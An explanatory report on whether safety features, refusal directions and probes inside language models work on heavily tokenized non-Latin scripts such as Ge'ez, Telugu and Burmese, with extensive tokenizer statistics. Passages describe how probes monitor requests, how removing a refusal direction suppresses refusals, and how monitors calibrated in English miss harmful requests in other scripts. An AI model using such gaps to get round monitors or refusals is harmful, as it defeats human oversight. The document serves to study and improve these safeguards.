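# Whether safety features and probes inside language models cover heavily split non-Latin scripts

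## Tokens, scripts and the internal safety tools

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Before the model runs, a separate program called the tokenizer splits the text into tokens, each of which may be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a single byte. Developers train many tokenizers mostly on English, so an ordinary English word usually becomes one or two tokens. Words in Ge'ez (the script of Amharic and Tigrinya), Burmese, Khmer or Telugu are often split into many more, some of which are not readable characters.

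Researchers have also built tools that read safety signals from the numbers inside a model rather than from its answers. The tools can use these signals to score how harmful a request is or to switch off the model's refusals. Researchers usually build them from prompts in English or a few other languages with plenty of text online, so they may not work on a request in Amharic that the tokenizer splits into single bytes. Almost all the direct evidence comes from open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, because the tools need access to a model's internals.

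### From characters to bytes

Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255, written as two hexadecimal digits (00 to FF). Nearly every web page converts characters to bytes using the UTF-8 standard, defined in *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646* (Yergeau, 2003). Each character has a Unicode number, and the size of that number determines how many bytes the character takes. English letters have low numbers and take one byte. Cyrillic, Greek, Hebrew and Arabic letters take two. Ge'ez and most scripts of South and Southeast Asia take three bytes per character, and emoji take four.

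| Script | Character | Bytes in UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|
| English | a | 61 |
| Cyrillic | г | D0 B3 |
| Devanagari | न | E0 A4 A8 |
| Telugu | క | E0 B0 95 |
| Burmese | က | E1 80 80 |
| Khmer | ក | E1 9E 80 |
| Ge'ez | ሰ | E1 88 B0 |

In a three-byte character, the first byte starts with the bits 1110 and the other two start with 10, which leaves 4 + 6 + 6 bits for the character's number. The Ge'ez letter ሰ has the number 1230 in hexadecimal, or 0001 001000 110000 in binary when grouped to fit. Adding the prefixes gives 11100001 10001000 10110000, which is E1 88 B0. Characters with neighbouring numbers therefore usually share their first two bytes and differ only in the last.

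### From bytes to tokens

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted it from a 1994 data-compression technique and applied it to characters. Many later tokenizers start from bytes, since 256 symbols are enough to write any text. Training counts every pair of adjacent symbols in a large body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol wherever it occurs, and repeats. After tens or hundreds of thousands of rounds, this produces an ordered list of merges, which the tokenizer applies in the same order to split new text. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (Foroutan, Meister and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example with two merges, b+a and then ba+b. The string "babab" starts as five symbols. The first merge turns it into ba, ba, b, and the second into ba, bab, which is two tokens.

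Since the loop always merges the most frequent pair, a language that supplies most of the training text gets most of the merges. Foroutan and colleagues' main criticism of the standard method is that, with a fixed vocabulary size, each place given to an English suffix is unavailable to a Khmer syllable. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (Shravan, 2026) sorts the outcomes for Indian scripts into regimes. A common word takes one or two tokens with whole-word merges, and perhaps two or three with merges for characters and word parts. With no merges, every character is split into its bytes, which takes three tokens per character.

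Tokenizers break text into bytes in one of two ways, which affects what the resulting tokens look like. The tokenizers of Qwen and Llama 3 are byte-level, meaning they merge bytes from the start and ignore character boundaries. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) shows an OpenAI tokenizer splitting the Devanagari letter अ into E0 A4 and 85, where the two-byte token encodes no character by itself. *BPE Stays on SCRIPT* (2025) describes how early merges in Thai can join a whole character to the first two bytes of the next one, and later merges then build on that token.

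Gemma's tokenizer merges characters instead and keeps single bytes only as a fallback. Its developers must first choose which characters to include in the vocabulary. According to *Data Mixture Inference* (2024), the usual setting includes enough characters to cover about 99.95% of the characters in the training text, and the tokenizer writes the rest as bytes. A script that makes up less than 0.05% of the text can therefore end up with no characters in the vocabulary. Every token in such a tokenizer is either valid text or a single byte, so multi-byte fragments of characters, such as E0 A4, do not arise.

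The Amharic greeting ሰላም, "selam", shows what fallback does to a word. It has three characters and nine bytes:

| Character | Unicode number | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| ሰ | U+1230 | E1 88 B0 |
| ላ | U+120B | E1 88 8B |
| ም | U+121D | E1 88 9D |

A tokenizer with no merges for Ge'ez splits the three-character word into nine tokens, one per byte. All three characters start with the bytes E1 88, so only the third byte of each tells them apart. E1 88 could begin any of 64 characters, and E1 alone doesn't identify the script, since Burmese and Khmer characters also start with it. If the tokenizer has learned only to merge E1 with 88, the word takes six tokens, three of them identical. Tokens that hold only some of a character's bytes are called byte fragments.

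Real tokenizers fall between the extremes. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) report in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* that 45% of Amharic tokens in Qwen3.8, a recent open Chinese model, are single-byte fragments. They attribute such rates to how much of a script the vocabulary covers, not to anything about the language.

### The residual stream

The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, using a lookup table. Each layer then computes an update from the current vector and adds it, and this running sum is called the residual stream. Layers also copy information between positions through attention, but in the models discussed here a position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions. The vector at the opening E1 of ሰላም therefore cannot contain the word, because the whole word is not available to the model until the ninth token.

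Gemma 3 4B, the main model in *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026), has 34 layers and a residual stream 2,560 numbers wide. A one-token word produces 34 vectors, one after each layer, and a nine-token word produces 306. Most safety tools read one or a few of these vectors. They read the residual stream because everything passes through it. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones. Below, h is the residual stream vector at a chosen layer and token position.

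### Sparse autoencoders

The numbers in h mean little one by one. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that tries to rewrite h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, which is a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, define it by an encoder and a decoder. In slightly simplified notation:

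a = σ(Eh + b)

ĥ = Da + c

The encoder multiplies h by a matrix E, adds a constant vector b, and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. In these SAEs σ leaves a number alone if it exceeds a threshold learned for that entry, and otherwise replaces it with zero. What remains is a, a list of activation strengths. The decoder multiplies the columns of D by those strengths and adds them up, with another constant c, to give ĥ, a reconstruction of h. Each column of D is a dictionary feature. In its basic form, training minimises

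‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in a),

so the SAE pays for inaccuracy and also for every feature it uses. The dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 hold from about 16,000 to a million features, and the training aims for somewhere between 10 and 150 of them to be active on a token.

Researchers hope that each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as legal language or requests for weapons. To find out what a feature responds to, they collect the texts that activate it most and usually have a language model write a short label from them. Safety researchers use dictionary features to see which concepts are active when a model misbehaves, and to turn individual features up or down. But no feature captures the part of h that the dictionary fails to rebuild, h − ĥ, as Qian and Scherrer stress. A label's accuracy also depends on the texts used to write it, so a feature labelled from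 English examples may respond to something else in Khmer, or not respond at all.

### Directions for refusal and harmfulness

A cheaper tool needs no second network, just two piles of prompts. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, give the standard recipe. Run harmful prompts through the model, record h at the final token of each, and average the results into a vector m⁺. Do the same with harmless prompts to get m⁻. The direction is the difference, scaled to length one:

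v = (m⁺ − m⁻) / ‖m⁺ − m⁻‖

The vector v points from the harmless cluster towards the harmful one. A new prompt's score is the dot product h·v, which measures how far its vector h lies in that direction. Researchers use v as a harmfulness direction to estimate how strongly the model represents a prompt as harmful.

One can also intervene. Removal takes out the part of h that lies along v:

h ← h − v(v·h)

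For example, if h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the score is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Removing v gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which has a score of zero, and leaves the part of h at right angles to v unchanged. Addition, h ← h + λv, moves the vector a distance λ towards the harmful side. If removing v suppresses refusal and adding it causes refusal, v is a refusal direction. Researchers use it to test what makes a model refuse, and anyone who has the model's weights can use it to remove the refusals.

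The same vector may pass both tests, but the two names describe different properties. A direction can sort prompts very well even if removing it has no effect.

Whether a direction is "English-built" also depends on the prompts used to compute it. Aziz and colleagues compare a direction from English prompts alone with one that pools ten languages, and use the pooled one for their main analyses. Three of the ten languages (Russian, Chinese and Japanese) use non-Latin scripts, though none has little text online.

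### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes h as its input. The common kind is logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w is a vector of weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts both until p is close to 1 on examples labelled harmful and close to 0 on harmless ones. The probe flags an input when p exceeds a threshold, which its builders usually set using a sample of labelled prompts. They use the probe to monitor requests. The model already computes h, so checking each request requires one more dot product, and the result can trigger a refusal or a review by a second system.

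A harmfulness direction with a threshold is itself a simple probe, with v in place of w. Calculating v as a difference of means uses only the centres of the two clusters, whereas logistic regression can fit w to any pattern that predicts the training labels, including accidental ones.

AUROC is the usual measure of how well a probe's scores rank prompts. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a probe can have an AUROC of 1 and still flag nothing if every score falls below it.

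### Three senses of coverage

Safety tools cover a script if the model internally separates harmful from harmless text in that script, a tool built on English text detects that separation correctly, and the model acts on it. Any one of these can fail while the other two work.

If a model has seen so little Khmer that it never learned the word for "poison", a request for help poisoning a well and a request for help cleaning one produce almost the same vector. A direction built from English gives both a low score, which accurately reflects what the vector contains, and the model answers both. The tool and the model's tendency to refuse are intact, but separation has failed because the two vectors are too similar. Moving the threshold will not help.

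Suppose a model handles Telugu well and refuses harmful Telugu requests. In English, the monitor scores harmless prompts between 0 and 1 and harmful ones between 3 and 4, so a developer sets the threshold at 2. In Telugu, every score is 2.5 lower. Harmful prompts score between 0.5 and 1.5, which is still higher than any harmless prompt but too low for the monitor to flag. A few labelled Telugu examples would be enough to correct the threshold. The problem would be harder to fix if the model separated Telugu prompts along an entirely different direction, because the monitor would then no longer rank harmful prompts above harmless ones.

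Finally, someone asks in Amharic for instructions for a weapon. The vector lies on the harmful side, the score exceeds the threshold, and the probe flags the request, but the model still writes the instructions. Its developers used mostly English examples to train it to refuse, and in Amharic the signal does not trigger a refusal.

An observer who sees only the answers cannot distinguish the Khmer case from the Amharic one, and Aziz and colleagues base their whole investigation on this point. The Telugu model would look safe to that observer, and the fault would appear only when someone relied on the monitor.

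### Why splitting might defeat the tools, and why it might not

It is reasonable to expect these tools to work less well on heavily split scripts. The English word "bomb" is normally one token with its own starting vector, so the model has something like its meaning from the first layer. A word split into byte fragments has no such vector, and the model needs several layers to assemble its meaning from pieces that also occur in thousands of unrelated words. A tool tuned on English reads at a fixed layer, which may come before the meaning is assembled. An SAE also reads one token at a time. In ሰላም, most of the nine positions come before there is a whole word for a feature to detect, so averaging a score over all positions would dilute any signal that appears at the end. The direction v may also be partly specific to English, because it captures any difference between the two sets of English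 prompts, including phrasing.

However, splitting a word into bytes loses no information. The nine bytes of ሰላም determine the word exactly, and a model with enough training can recombine them. Directions and many probes read only the final token, which can draw on the entire prompt. When a fixed template ends the prompt, that token is the same in every language. Qian and Scherrer summarise earlier work in which the first layers map different languages into a shared space, the middle layers work in that space, and the last layers turn the result into a particular language. The shared space seems to lean towards English, which, if anything, should help a tool built in English. The SAEs are not necessarily built from English text alone, since McDougall and colleagues trained theirs on the same distribution of text as Gemma 3.

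Much then depends on whether the model has assembled the word by the layer and position where the tool reads. That depends on how much of the script the model saw in training as well as on how heavily the word is split, and the two effects are hard to separate. A script gets few merges because it is rare in the tokenizer's training text, and it is usually rare in the model's training text too. A tool that fails on Amharic may be failing because of the byte fragments or because the model knows little Amharic. Heavy splitting and scarce training text do not always go together, however. When Zhang and colleagues passed identical samples through three tokenizers, Hebrew hardly ever fell back to bytes in one but did so constantly in another.

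## How heavily different scripts are split

The usual measure of splitting is fertility, the average number of tokens a tokenizer produces per word. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) compares tokenizers on FLORES-200, about 2,000 sentences professionally translated into some 200 languages. The Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 tokenizers all produce between 1.24 and 1.28 tokens per word on the English sentences. On the same sentences in Nepali, which uses the Devanagari script, they produce 3.76, 6.57 and 3.13 respectively.

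### Counting words

Fertility depends on what counts as a word. Thai, Lao, Khmer and Burmese have spaces between phrases rather than between words, so a program that divides text at spaces treats a whole phrase as one word. *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* (2026) finds that the average stretch of Burmese between two spaces has 5.1 syllables.

Japanese, which is also written without spaces, shows how large the distortion can be. Chiu (2026) reports that the tokenizer of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, produces 56 times as many tokens per word in Japanese as in English. But Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023) found in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* that the same tokenizer produces only three times as many tokens when the sentences are the same. Most of the 56-fold gap must therefore come from how words are counted, since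 one Japanese "word" holds roughly as much as 19 English words.

Software can use a dictionary to divide Thai or Khmer text into words, but fertility (the number of tokens per word) then depends on the software. The counting convention matters even for languages with spaces. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) counts tokens in 1,000 Nepali texts written in Latin letters, and changing the convention moved fertility about as much as changing the tokenizer. But the tokenizers ranked in the same order under every convention, so fertility is safer for comparing tokenizers on one language than for comparing languages.

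Languages also fit different amounts of meaning into a word. The Amharic word አልመጣም means "he did not come", so a tokenizer could split it into four tokens and still use no more than it would for the English sentence.

Two tokenizers can split a similar share of words but produce very different numbers of tokens. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a large multilingual training dataset, reports both the share of words split and fertility, the average number of tokens per word. On Telugu, Gemma's tokenizer splits 74% of words and Llama 3's splits 76%, but Gemma's averages 3.5 tokens per word and Llama 3's averages 10.1.

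### Comparing translations

To avoid word counts, Petrov and colleagues divided the number of tokens in a translated text by the number in the English version, and called the result the premium. With the tokenizer that GPT-4 and the original ChatGPT shared, premiums ranged from about 1.5 for Portuguese to 15 for Shan, a language of Myanmar whose script is closely related to Burmese. The premium for Burmese was 11.7. The tokenizer split one Shan word for "you", written with a consonant and three signs, into nine tokens, while the English word took one.

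Some of the gap remains even without a learned vocabulary. ByT5, a model that reads raw bytes, needs 3.94 times as many tokens for Shan as for English and 0.87 times as many for Yue Chinese. For CANINE, which gives every character one token, the figures are 1.42 and 0.31. In both models, Shan takes more than four times as many tokens as Yue Chinese. The same content takes a different number of characters in different languages, and UTF-8 uses one to four bytes for each character.

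It helps to separate this part from the tokenizer's contribution:

premium = (bytes in language L ÷ bytes in English) × (bytes per English token ÷ bytes per token in L)

In *A Bit of a Problem*, Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024) call the first factor the byte premium and compute it for 1,155 languages. No tokenizer can change it. The ByT5 results give a byte premium of 3.51 for Burmese. An English token holds about 4.9 bytes in recent tokenizers, so a token premium of 11.7 means that the average Burmese token held 3.51 × 4.9 ÷ 11.7 ≈ 1.5 bytes, or half a character. GPT-2's token premium for Burmese was 16.9, almost exactly the 3.51 × 4.9 ≈ 17 that one token per byte would give.

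*Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) raised the same fairness problem at about the same time, starting from OpenAI's per-token prices. In its sample of 22 languages, ChatGPT's tokenizer needed up to five times as many tokens for languages with their own script, such as Telugu and Georgian, as for languages in Latin script.

Ahia and colleagues also tested whether a shortage of text in the tokenizer's training data was the only reason some scripts are split more heavily than others. They trained new tokenizers on parallel text, with one language per script, so that every script had the same content and the same share of the data. The gaps between scripts shrank as the vocabulary grew from 5,000 to 50,000 tokens but never closed. They concluded that a script's properties matter as well as the amount of text in it. The experiment measured only the number of tokens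 and didn't test what a model learns from them.

To reduce this splitting, Petrov and colleagues proposed giving other languages more of the vocabulary. They calculated that with only a third of GPT-4's vocabulary, English text would become about 10% longer in tokens. The increase is small because most of the entries are rare words or parts of words.

Premiums from different studies don't always measure the same thing. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, point out that a tokenizer can have a low premium because it splits English inefficiently. Sarvam-1, an Indian model, needs 1.07 times as many tokens for Marathi as for English, but it uses 17% more tokens for English than GPT-4o does. Measured against GPT-4o's English count, its Marathi premium is 1.25.

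Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, divides a language's fertility (tokens per word) by that of English instead of dividing token counts. The two methods agree only if the translation has as many words as the English text. For Nepali on Qwen2.5, dividing the fertilities gives 6.57 ÷ 1.26 ≈ 5.2, while Arimbur and colleagues' token counts give 4.4. Somide's figures for Amharic are probably also too high, because Amharic often uses one word where English uses several.

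### Whole characters or bytes

Neither fertility nor the premium distinguishes readable tokens from byte fragments. The Hindi word नमक ("salt") has three letters, and a tokenizer that has the letters but not the word in its vocabulary splits it into three readable tokens. The Amharic word ና ("come!") has one letter, and a tokenizer without that letter in its vocabulary splits it into three single-byte tokens. Both words have a fertility of 3, but only the Amharic tokens are byte fragments. To tell such cases apart, one has to measure the share of tokens that are byte fragments.

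*Efficiency Measured in English* (2026) reports that when TinyLlama, a small open model, tokenizes Odia, a language of eastern India with its own script, 93.6% of the tokens are bytes with no readable content. The usual check for tokenizer failure does not detect this, because it counts how often the tokenizer outputs an "unknown" marker, and a tokenizer with byte fallback never does. TinyLlama therefore gets a perfect score of 0% on Odia. Older tokenizers without fallback may drop characters they cannot represent, which makes their fertility look better than it is.

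Counting only single-byte tokens can underestimate how many character fragments a byte-level tokenizer produces, because it also forms two-byte fragments. When ሰላም is split into six tokens, all six are fragments, but only three are single bytes. The 45% figure that Zhang and colleagues report for Amharic in Qwen3.8 includes only single-byte tokens, so the share of unreadable tokens may be higher.

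Few studies publish the share of fragments, but the premium gives a rough idea of it. An English token holds about 4.9 characters. For a language that needs about as many characters as English, one token per character gives a premium of around 5, and one token per byte in a three-byte script gives around 15. Hindi has a premium of 4.8 in GPT-4's tokenizer, and Arimbur and colleagues confirm that it averages about one character per token. Telugu's premium is 8.3, which is too high for every token to be a whole character. Odia's is 12.5, which implies that nearly all its tokens are single bytes. Burmese needs somewhat more characters than English, so the corresponding premiums are about 6 for characters and 17 for bytes. Ge'ez needs fewer because each letter stands for a consonant and a vowel together, so both figures are lower.

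Some splitting into whole characters is caused by a fixed rule rather than by missing vocabulary. Before a tokenizer applies its merges, it usually uses such a rule to cut the text into chunks, and no merge can cross the edge of a chunk. The rules in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 build chunks out of letters. Unicode classes the vowel signs of Indian scripts as marks, not letters, so a chunk ends wherever one appears. The word हिन्दी ("Hindi") has three letters and three marks, and the rule cuts it into four chunks, so it takes at least four tokens however large the vocabulary is.

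*Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* tests how much this matters by adding up to 32,000 merges for one language to Llama 3's tokenizer. For Bengali, the new merges alone reduced the premium from 5.84 to 2.29, and also correcting the rule reduced it to 1.01. For Hindi, the merges alone reduced the premium only from 2.52 to 2.38, and correcting the rule brought it to 1.17. Llama 3 already had most of the Hindi merges that its rule allows, so the rule caused nearly all the extra tokens in Hindi, while most of those in Bengali came from missing merges. The rule may also explain part of what Ahia and colleagues attributed to the properties of scripts.

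### What newer vocabularies changed

Arimbur and colleagues repeated the comparison of translations in November 2026 for every language of India in FLORES-200. Five of the 25 show the range:

| Language | GPT-4 | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Mistral-Nemo | GPT-4o | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi (Devanagari) | 4.78 | 4.43 | 2.81 | 1.79 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Telugu | 8.32 | 7.02 | 3.77 | 2.27 | 1.94 | 1.46 |
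| Odia | 12.48 | 9.73 | 5.58 | 12.93 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali (Ol Chiki) | 12.76 | 8.93 | 6.44 | 12.45 | 13.72 | 1.81 |
| Mizo (Latin) | 1.96 | 1.94 | 1.95 | 1.87 | 1.81 | 1.78 |

Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI doubled the vocabulary from about 100,000 tokens to 200,000, and the premium for Telugu fell by 77%. The median premium across all 25 languages fell from 4.98 to 1.82. The GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 tokenizers are still current. OpenAI's software library assigns GPT-4o's tokenizer to GPT-5, and the DeepSeek-V4 models split ordinary text exactly as DeepSeek-V3 does.

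But progress has been very uneven. Mistral-Nemo's tokenizer splits Telugu lightly but splits Odia, a script from the same family, more heavily than GPT-4's does. Santali, which about seven million people speak, takes slightly more tokens in GPT-4o's tokenizer than in GPT-4's. Mizo has a token premium of nearly 2 in every tokenizer even though it uses Latin letters, so a familiar script doesn't eliminate the extra tokens for a language with little text online.

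The developers' choice of scripts seems to matter more than vocabulary size. Sarvam-1 has only 68,096 tokens, a third as many as GPT-4o, but needs just 1.16 times as many tokens for Telugu as for English. Its developers evidently gave few of those tokens to Arabic script, since Urdu needs 7.4 times as many tokens as English. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) describes a tokenizer that reserves part of its vocabulary for every language of India. One version needs 27% as many tokens as GPT-4o for Odia and 14% as many for Santali. Because the vocabulary size was fixed, reserving this space meant that English and other European languages needed more tokens. A later version made up for this by merging common sequences of words into single tokens.

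Romanized text provides the clearest sign that much of the heavy splitting is due to the script rather than the language. Arimbur and colleagues compared 10,000 Telugu strings from Wikipedia with versions romanized by native speakers. The romanized versions needed 25% as many tokens as the Telugu-script originals in GPT-4's tokenizer and 29% as many in Qwen2.5's. In GPT-4o's tokenizer they needed 90% as many, because its newer vocabulary covers Telugu script almost as well as romanized Telugu.

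A tokenizer that produces fewer tokens does not necessarily split words into more meaningful parts. On Hindi and Marathi words that linguists had divided into stems and endings, no tokenizer in the study made more than 35% of its splits at the boundaries between those parts.

### The tokenizers in the safety studies

Most studies of safety features and probes use open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Aya families. *FineWeb2* reports tokens per word on Hindi and Telugu Wikipedia. It covers Cohere's Command-R rather than Aya Expanse, but Cohere makes both models and their vocabularies are the same size. The Ge'ez figures below are the average of Amharic and Tigrinya relative to English. They come from Somide, who measured Qwen 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4. The Qwen and Aya entries are calculated from Somide's averages for non-Latin scripts.

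| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Hindi, tokens per word | Telugu, tokens per word | Ge'ez, relative to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 and 3 | 152,000 | 4.0 | 8.4 | about 4.9 |
| Llama 3 | 128,000 | 2.7 | 10.1 | 9.3 |
| Gemma 2 | 256,000 | 2.2 | 3.5 | – |
| Gemma 3 and 4 | 262,000 | – | – | 2.7 (Gemma 4) |
| Command-R and Aya Expanse | 255,000 | 3.4 | 9.7 | about 7.8 |

Qwen2.5 and Qwen 3 can share a row because their tokenizers gave identical output on all 1,000 texts in *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali*, and their premiums for Hindi and Bengali differ by at most 0.01. Shravan reports that Gemma 3 averages 2.7 tokens per word on Indian languages in FLORES-200, compared with 10.4 for Llama 3.1.

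Llama 3's tokenizer is the most uneven of these. It splits Hindi fairly lightly but Telugu about as heavily as any current tokenizer, so a safety tool that works on Hindi in Llama 3 has passed a much easier test than one that works on Telugu. Aya Expanse's tokenizer does little better than Llama 3's on Telugu and worse than Qwen's on Ge'ez, even though Cohere built Aya Expanse as a multilingual model and gave it a vocabulary twice as large as Llama 3's.

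Newer tokenizers split Burmese less heavily than GPT-4's, for which Petrov and colleagues measured a premium of 11.7. The premium is about 3.2 for GPT-4o's tokenizer and 4.8 for Gemma 2's, which both use fewer than one token per character. It is still about 8.9 for Aya Expanse's, so many of the tokens must be fragments of characters. Arimbur and colleagues measured only Indian languages and Somide only African ones, so neither comparison includes Khmer.

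As of the end of 2026, whether a script is split into bytes depends heavily on the model's tokenizer. Gemma 2, Mistral-Nemo and OpenAI's tokenizers since GPT-4o mostly keep Devanagari, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu as whole characters or longer pieces. Llama 3, Qwen and Command-R still break Telugu into bytes.

New tokenizers differ most in how heavily they split Ge'ez, the script used for Amharic and Tigrinya. Meta enlarged the vocabulary from 128,000 to about 200,000 tokens between Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, and the average token count for the two languages fell from 9.3 times that of English to 3.2 times. Gemma 4 uses about three tokens per Amharic word, too few for byte-by-byte splitting, since even a three-letter word has nine bytes. GPT-5's tokenizer uses nine tokens per word. Coverage of Odia also varies widely, from good in Sarvam's later models to almost none in Mistral-Nemo.

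Little has changed for the smallest scripts. N'Ko, a West African alphabet, takes between 8.6 and 8.9 times as many tokens as English in all but one of the eleven tokenizers Somide tested, and about 6 times as many in Qwen 3. Among the tokenizers in Arimbur and colleagues' comparison, only the one shared by Sarvam-30B and Sarvam-105B encodes Ol Chiki in a reasonable number of tokens.

A model keeps the tokenizer its developers trained it with, so safety results from Llama 3 or Qwen2.5 reflect heavier splitting of Telugu and Amharic than a Gemma 4 user would encounter. Those results are a better guide to what happens with Odia or N'Ko in models whose tokenizers still lack those scripts.

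### Cost and usable context

Companies that sell access to models usually charge per token, so text that is split into more tokens costs proportionally more. Arimbur and colleagues estimate the cost of a hypothetical customer-service bot on GPT-4o that handles 100,000 chats a month. At November 2026 prices, it would cost about 57,000 rupees in English, 110,000 in Telugu and 284,000 in Odia. Switching to a cheaper model can more than offset the extra cost, since the English version costs 16 times as much on GPT-4o as on Sarvam-105B.

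More tokens also take longer to process, though how much longer is less certain. Attention compares every token with the others, so this part of the work grows with the square of the text's length. On that basis, *The Token Tax* (2025) estimates that doubling the number of tokens quadruples the training cost. But the work in the rest of the model grows only in proportion to length, and it can account for most of the processing on texts of ordinary size. When Petrov and colleagues timed RoBERTa, an older language model, its processing time rose linearly with the number of tokens. Shan had almost 19 times as many tokens as English but took just under twice as long.

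A model can read only a fixed number of tokens at once, so a language with a premium of P fits 1/P as much content as English. With Qwen2.5's tokenizer, a window of 128,000 tokens holds as much content in Telugu as about 18,000 tokens hold in English. Somide calculates that with GPT-5's tokenizer, a window of the same size holds 105,000 English words or 14,000 Amharic words, although each Amharic word carries more content.

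In 2023, heavy splitting limited what people could do with a model. ChatGPT's context window was 4,096 tokens. Ahia and colleagues tried to improve its summaries by putting worked examples in the prompt, but for most of the Telugu and Amharic articles, not even one example fitted. Context windows are much larger now, but a long document or conversation still reaches the limit much sooner in a heavily split script. Petrov and colleagues warn that this could weaken automated content moderation in the affected languages.

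Heavy splitting also increases the compute needed to monitor a model's internals at every token. In Qwen2.5, a sparse autoencoder that runs at every position must decompose seven times as many vectors for a Telugu prompt as for its English translation. A probe that reads only the final token needs the same compute in any language once the model has processed the prompt.

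## How a model builds meaning from split words

A tool that reads the residual stream can find a word's meaning only after the model has assembled the word from its tokens, a process researchers call detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) dates the name to 2022, when researchers found neurons in a model's first layers that responded to "Libertarian", which the tokenizer had split into "Libert" and "arian".

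### Joining the pieces

In each layer, after attention has copied information between positions, a feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, worked out what attention and the feed-forward networks each contribute in Llama 2 7B, an English-dominated model with 32 layers. They took English words that are normally a single token, split each into two pieces, and compared the vector at the last piece with the one the model computes for the intact word. They measured cosine similarity near the end of the network, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. "Poor", split into "po" and "or", scored 0.91, while "error", split into "err" and "or", scored 0.48.

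Both words end in "or", so any difference at that position must come from the first piece. Busigin and Pinter copied the output of attention in layer 1 (the second, since they count from 0) from the run on the successful word into the run on the failed one. Across 6,409 such pairs, the final vector moved 53% of the way towards the successful word. In other pairs, such as "folder" and "food", the words shared their first piece, "fo". For these pairs, copying attention's output closed only 1% of the gap, but copying the feed-forward network's output closed 53%. So attention brings a trace of the earlier piece to the last position, and the feed-forward network combines it with the last piece to form the word.

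Words split into more pieces take more layers to assemble, though not in proportion. Llama 2 had mostly assembled two-piece words by layer 2 and six-piece words by layer 6, with the middle pieces relaying information from the first. After the third piece, each additional piece added less than one layer. At that rate, the model would assemble the nine bytes of ሰላም into a word by about layer 9 of 32, but this estimate extrapolates from English words of at most six pieces. The same two steps appeared in all twelve models in the study. They took one to five layers in models with rotary position encoding, the method of tracking word order that Llama, Qwen and Gemma use.

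The outcome depends on where a word is split, not only on how many pieces it has. When Llama 2 received "advanced" as "ad" and "vanced", it predicted sensible continuations such as "technology". When it received "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft", as if the "d" had started a new word.

Words that actually take several tokens have no whole-word vector to compare against. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) put the vector from such a word's last token into a new prompt and asked the model to repeat the word. Llama 2 7B could repeat 64% of these words in English from vectors taken at layers 5 to 7. It could not repeat 22.6% of them from any layer.

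Kaplan and colleagues also showed that the model uses the assembled word. They split country names in two and asked for the capitals, which Llama 2 got right 88% of the time. Accuracy fell to 41% when they removed the feed-forward updates that carried the country's name, and to 74% when they removed the same number of random updates.

As a model combines the pieces of a split word, the individual pieces become harder to identify from its internal vectors. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained probes to identify the current and preceding tokens from a single vector. Llama 2, for example, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". At the last piece of such words, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers of both Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. It did not drop this way at other positions.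 If the same happens in other scripts, a vector read after these layers should depend less on how the tokenizer split the word.

Models can also assemble words from single letters. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on English questions fed in one character at a time. On easy science questions, accuracy fell from 96.8% to 93.3% for Gemma 2 9B and from 95.6% to 93.3% for Qwen2.5 7B, but from 88.6% to 52.8% for Llama 3.2 3B. Subtracting the assembled words from the early layers made all three models perform worse. Blocking attention between the letters of a word in the first five layers made word assembly less successful.

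How early a model assembles the original tokens seems to matter as much as whether it assembles them at all. Llama assembled only about a quarter of them in its early layers and most of the others much later, when removing them no longer affected its answers. But timing doesn't explain all the differences between models. Yang and colleagues could detect only about half of the original tokens at any layer of Qwen, which still answered almost as well as before.

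### From letters to byte fragments

Nearly all of this evidence comes from English. In the one exception, Kaplan and colleagues gave Llama 2 new single tokens for common Arabic words, built from the vectors at the words' last pieces. The model's accuracy at predicting the next token stayed almost the same, at 53.2% compared with 53.5%. Even the letter-by-letter test is weak evidence about byte fragments, because an English letter is readable and often appears by itself in training text, unlike the byte E1.

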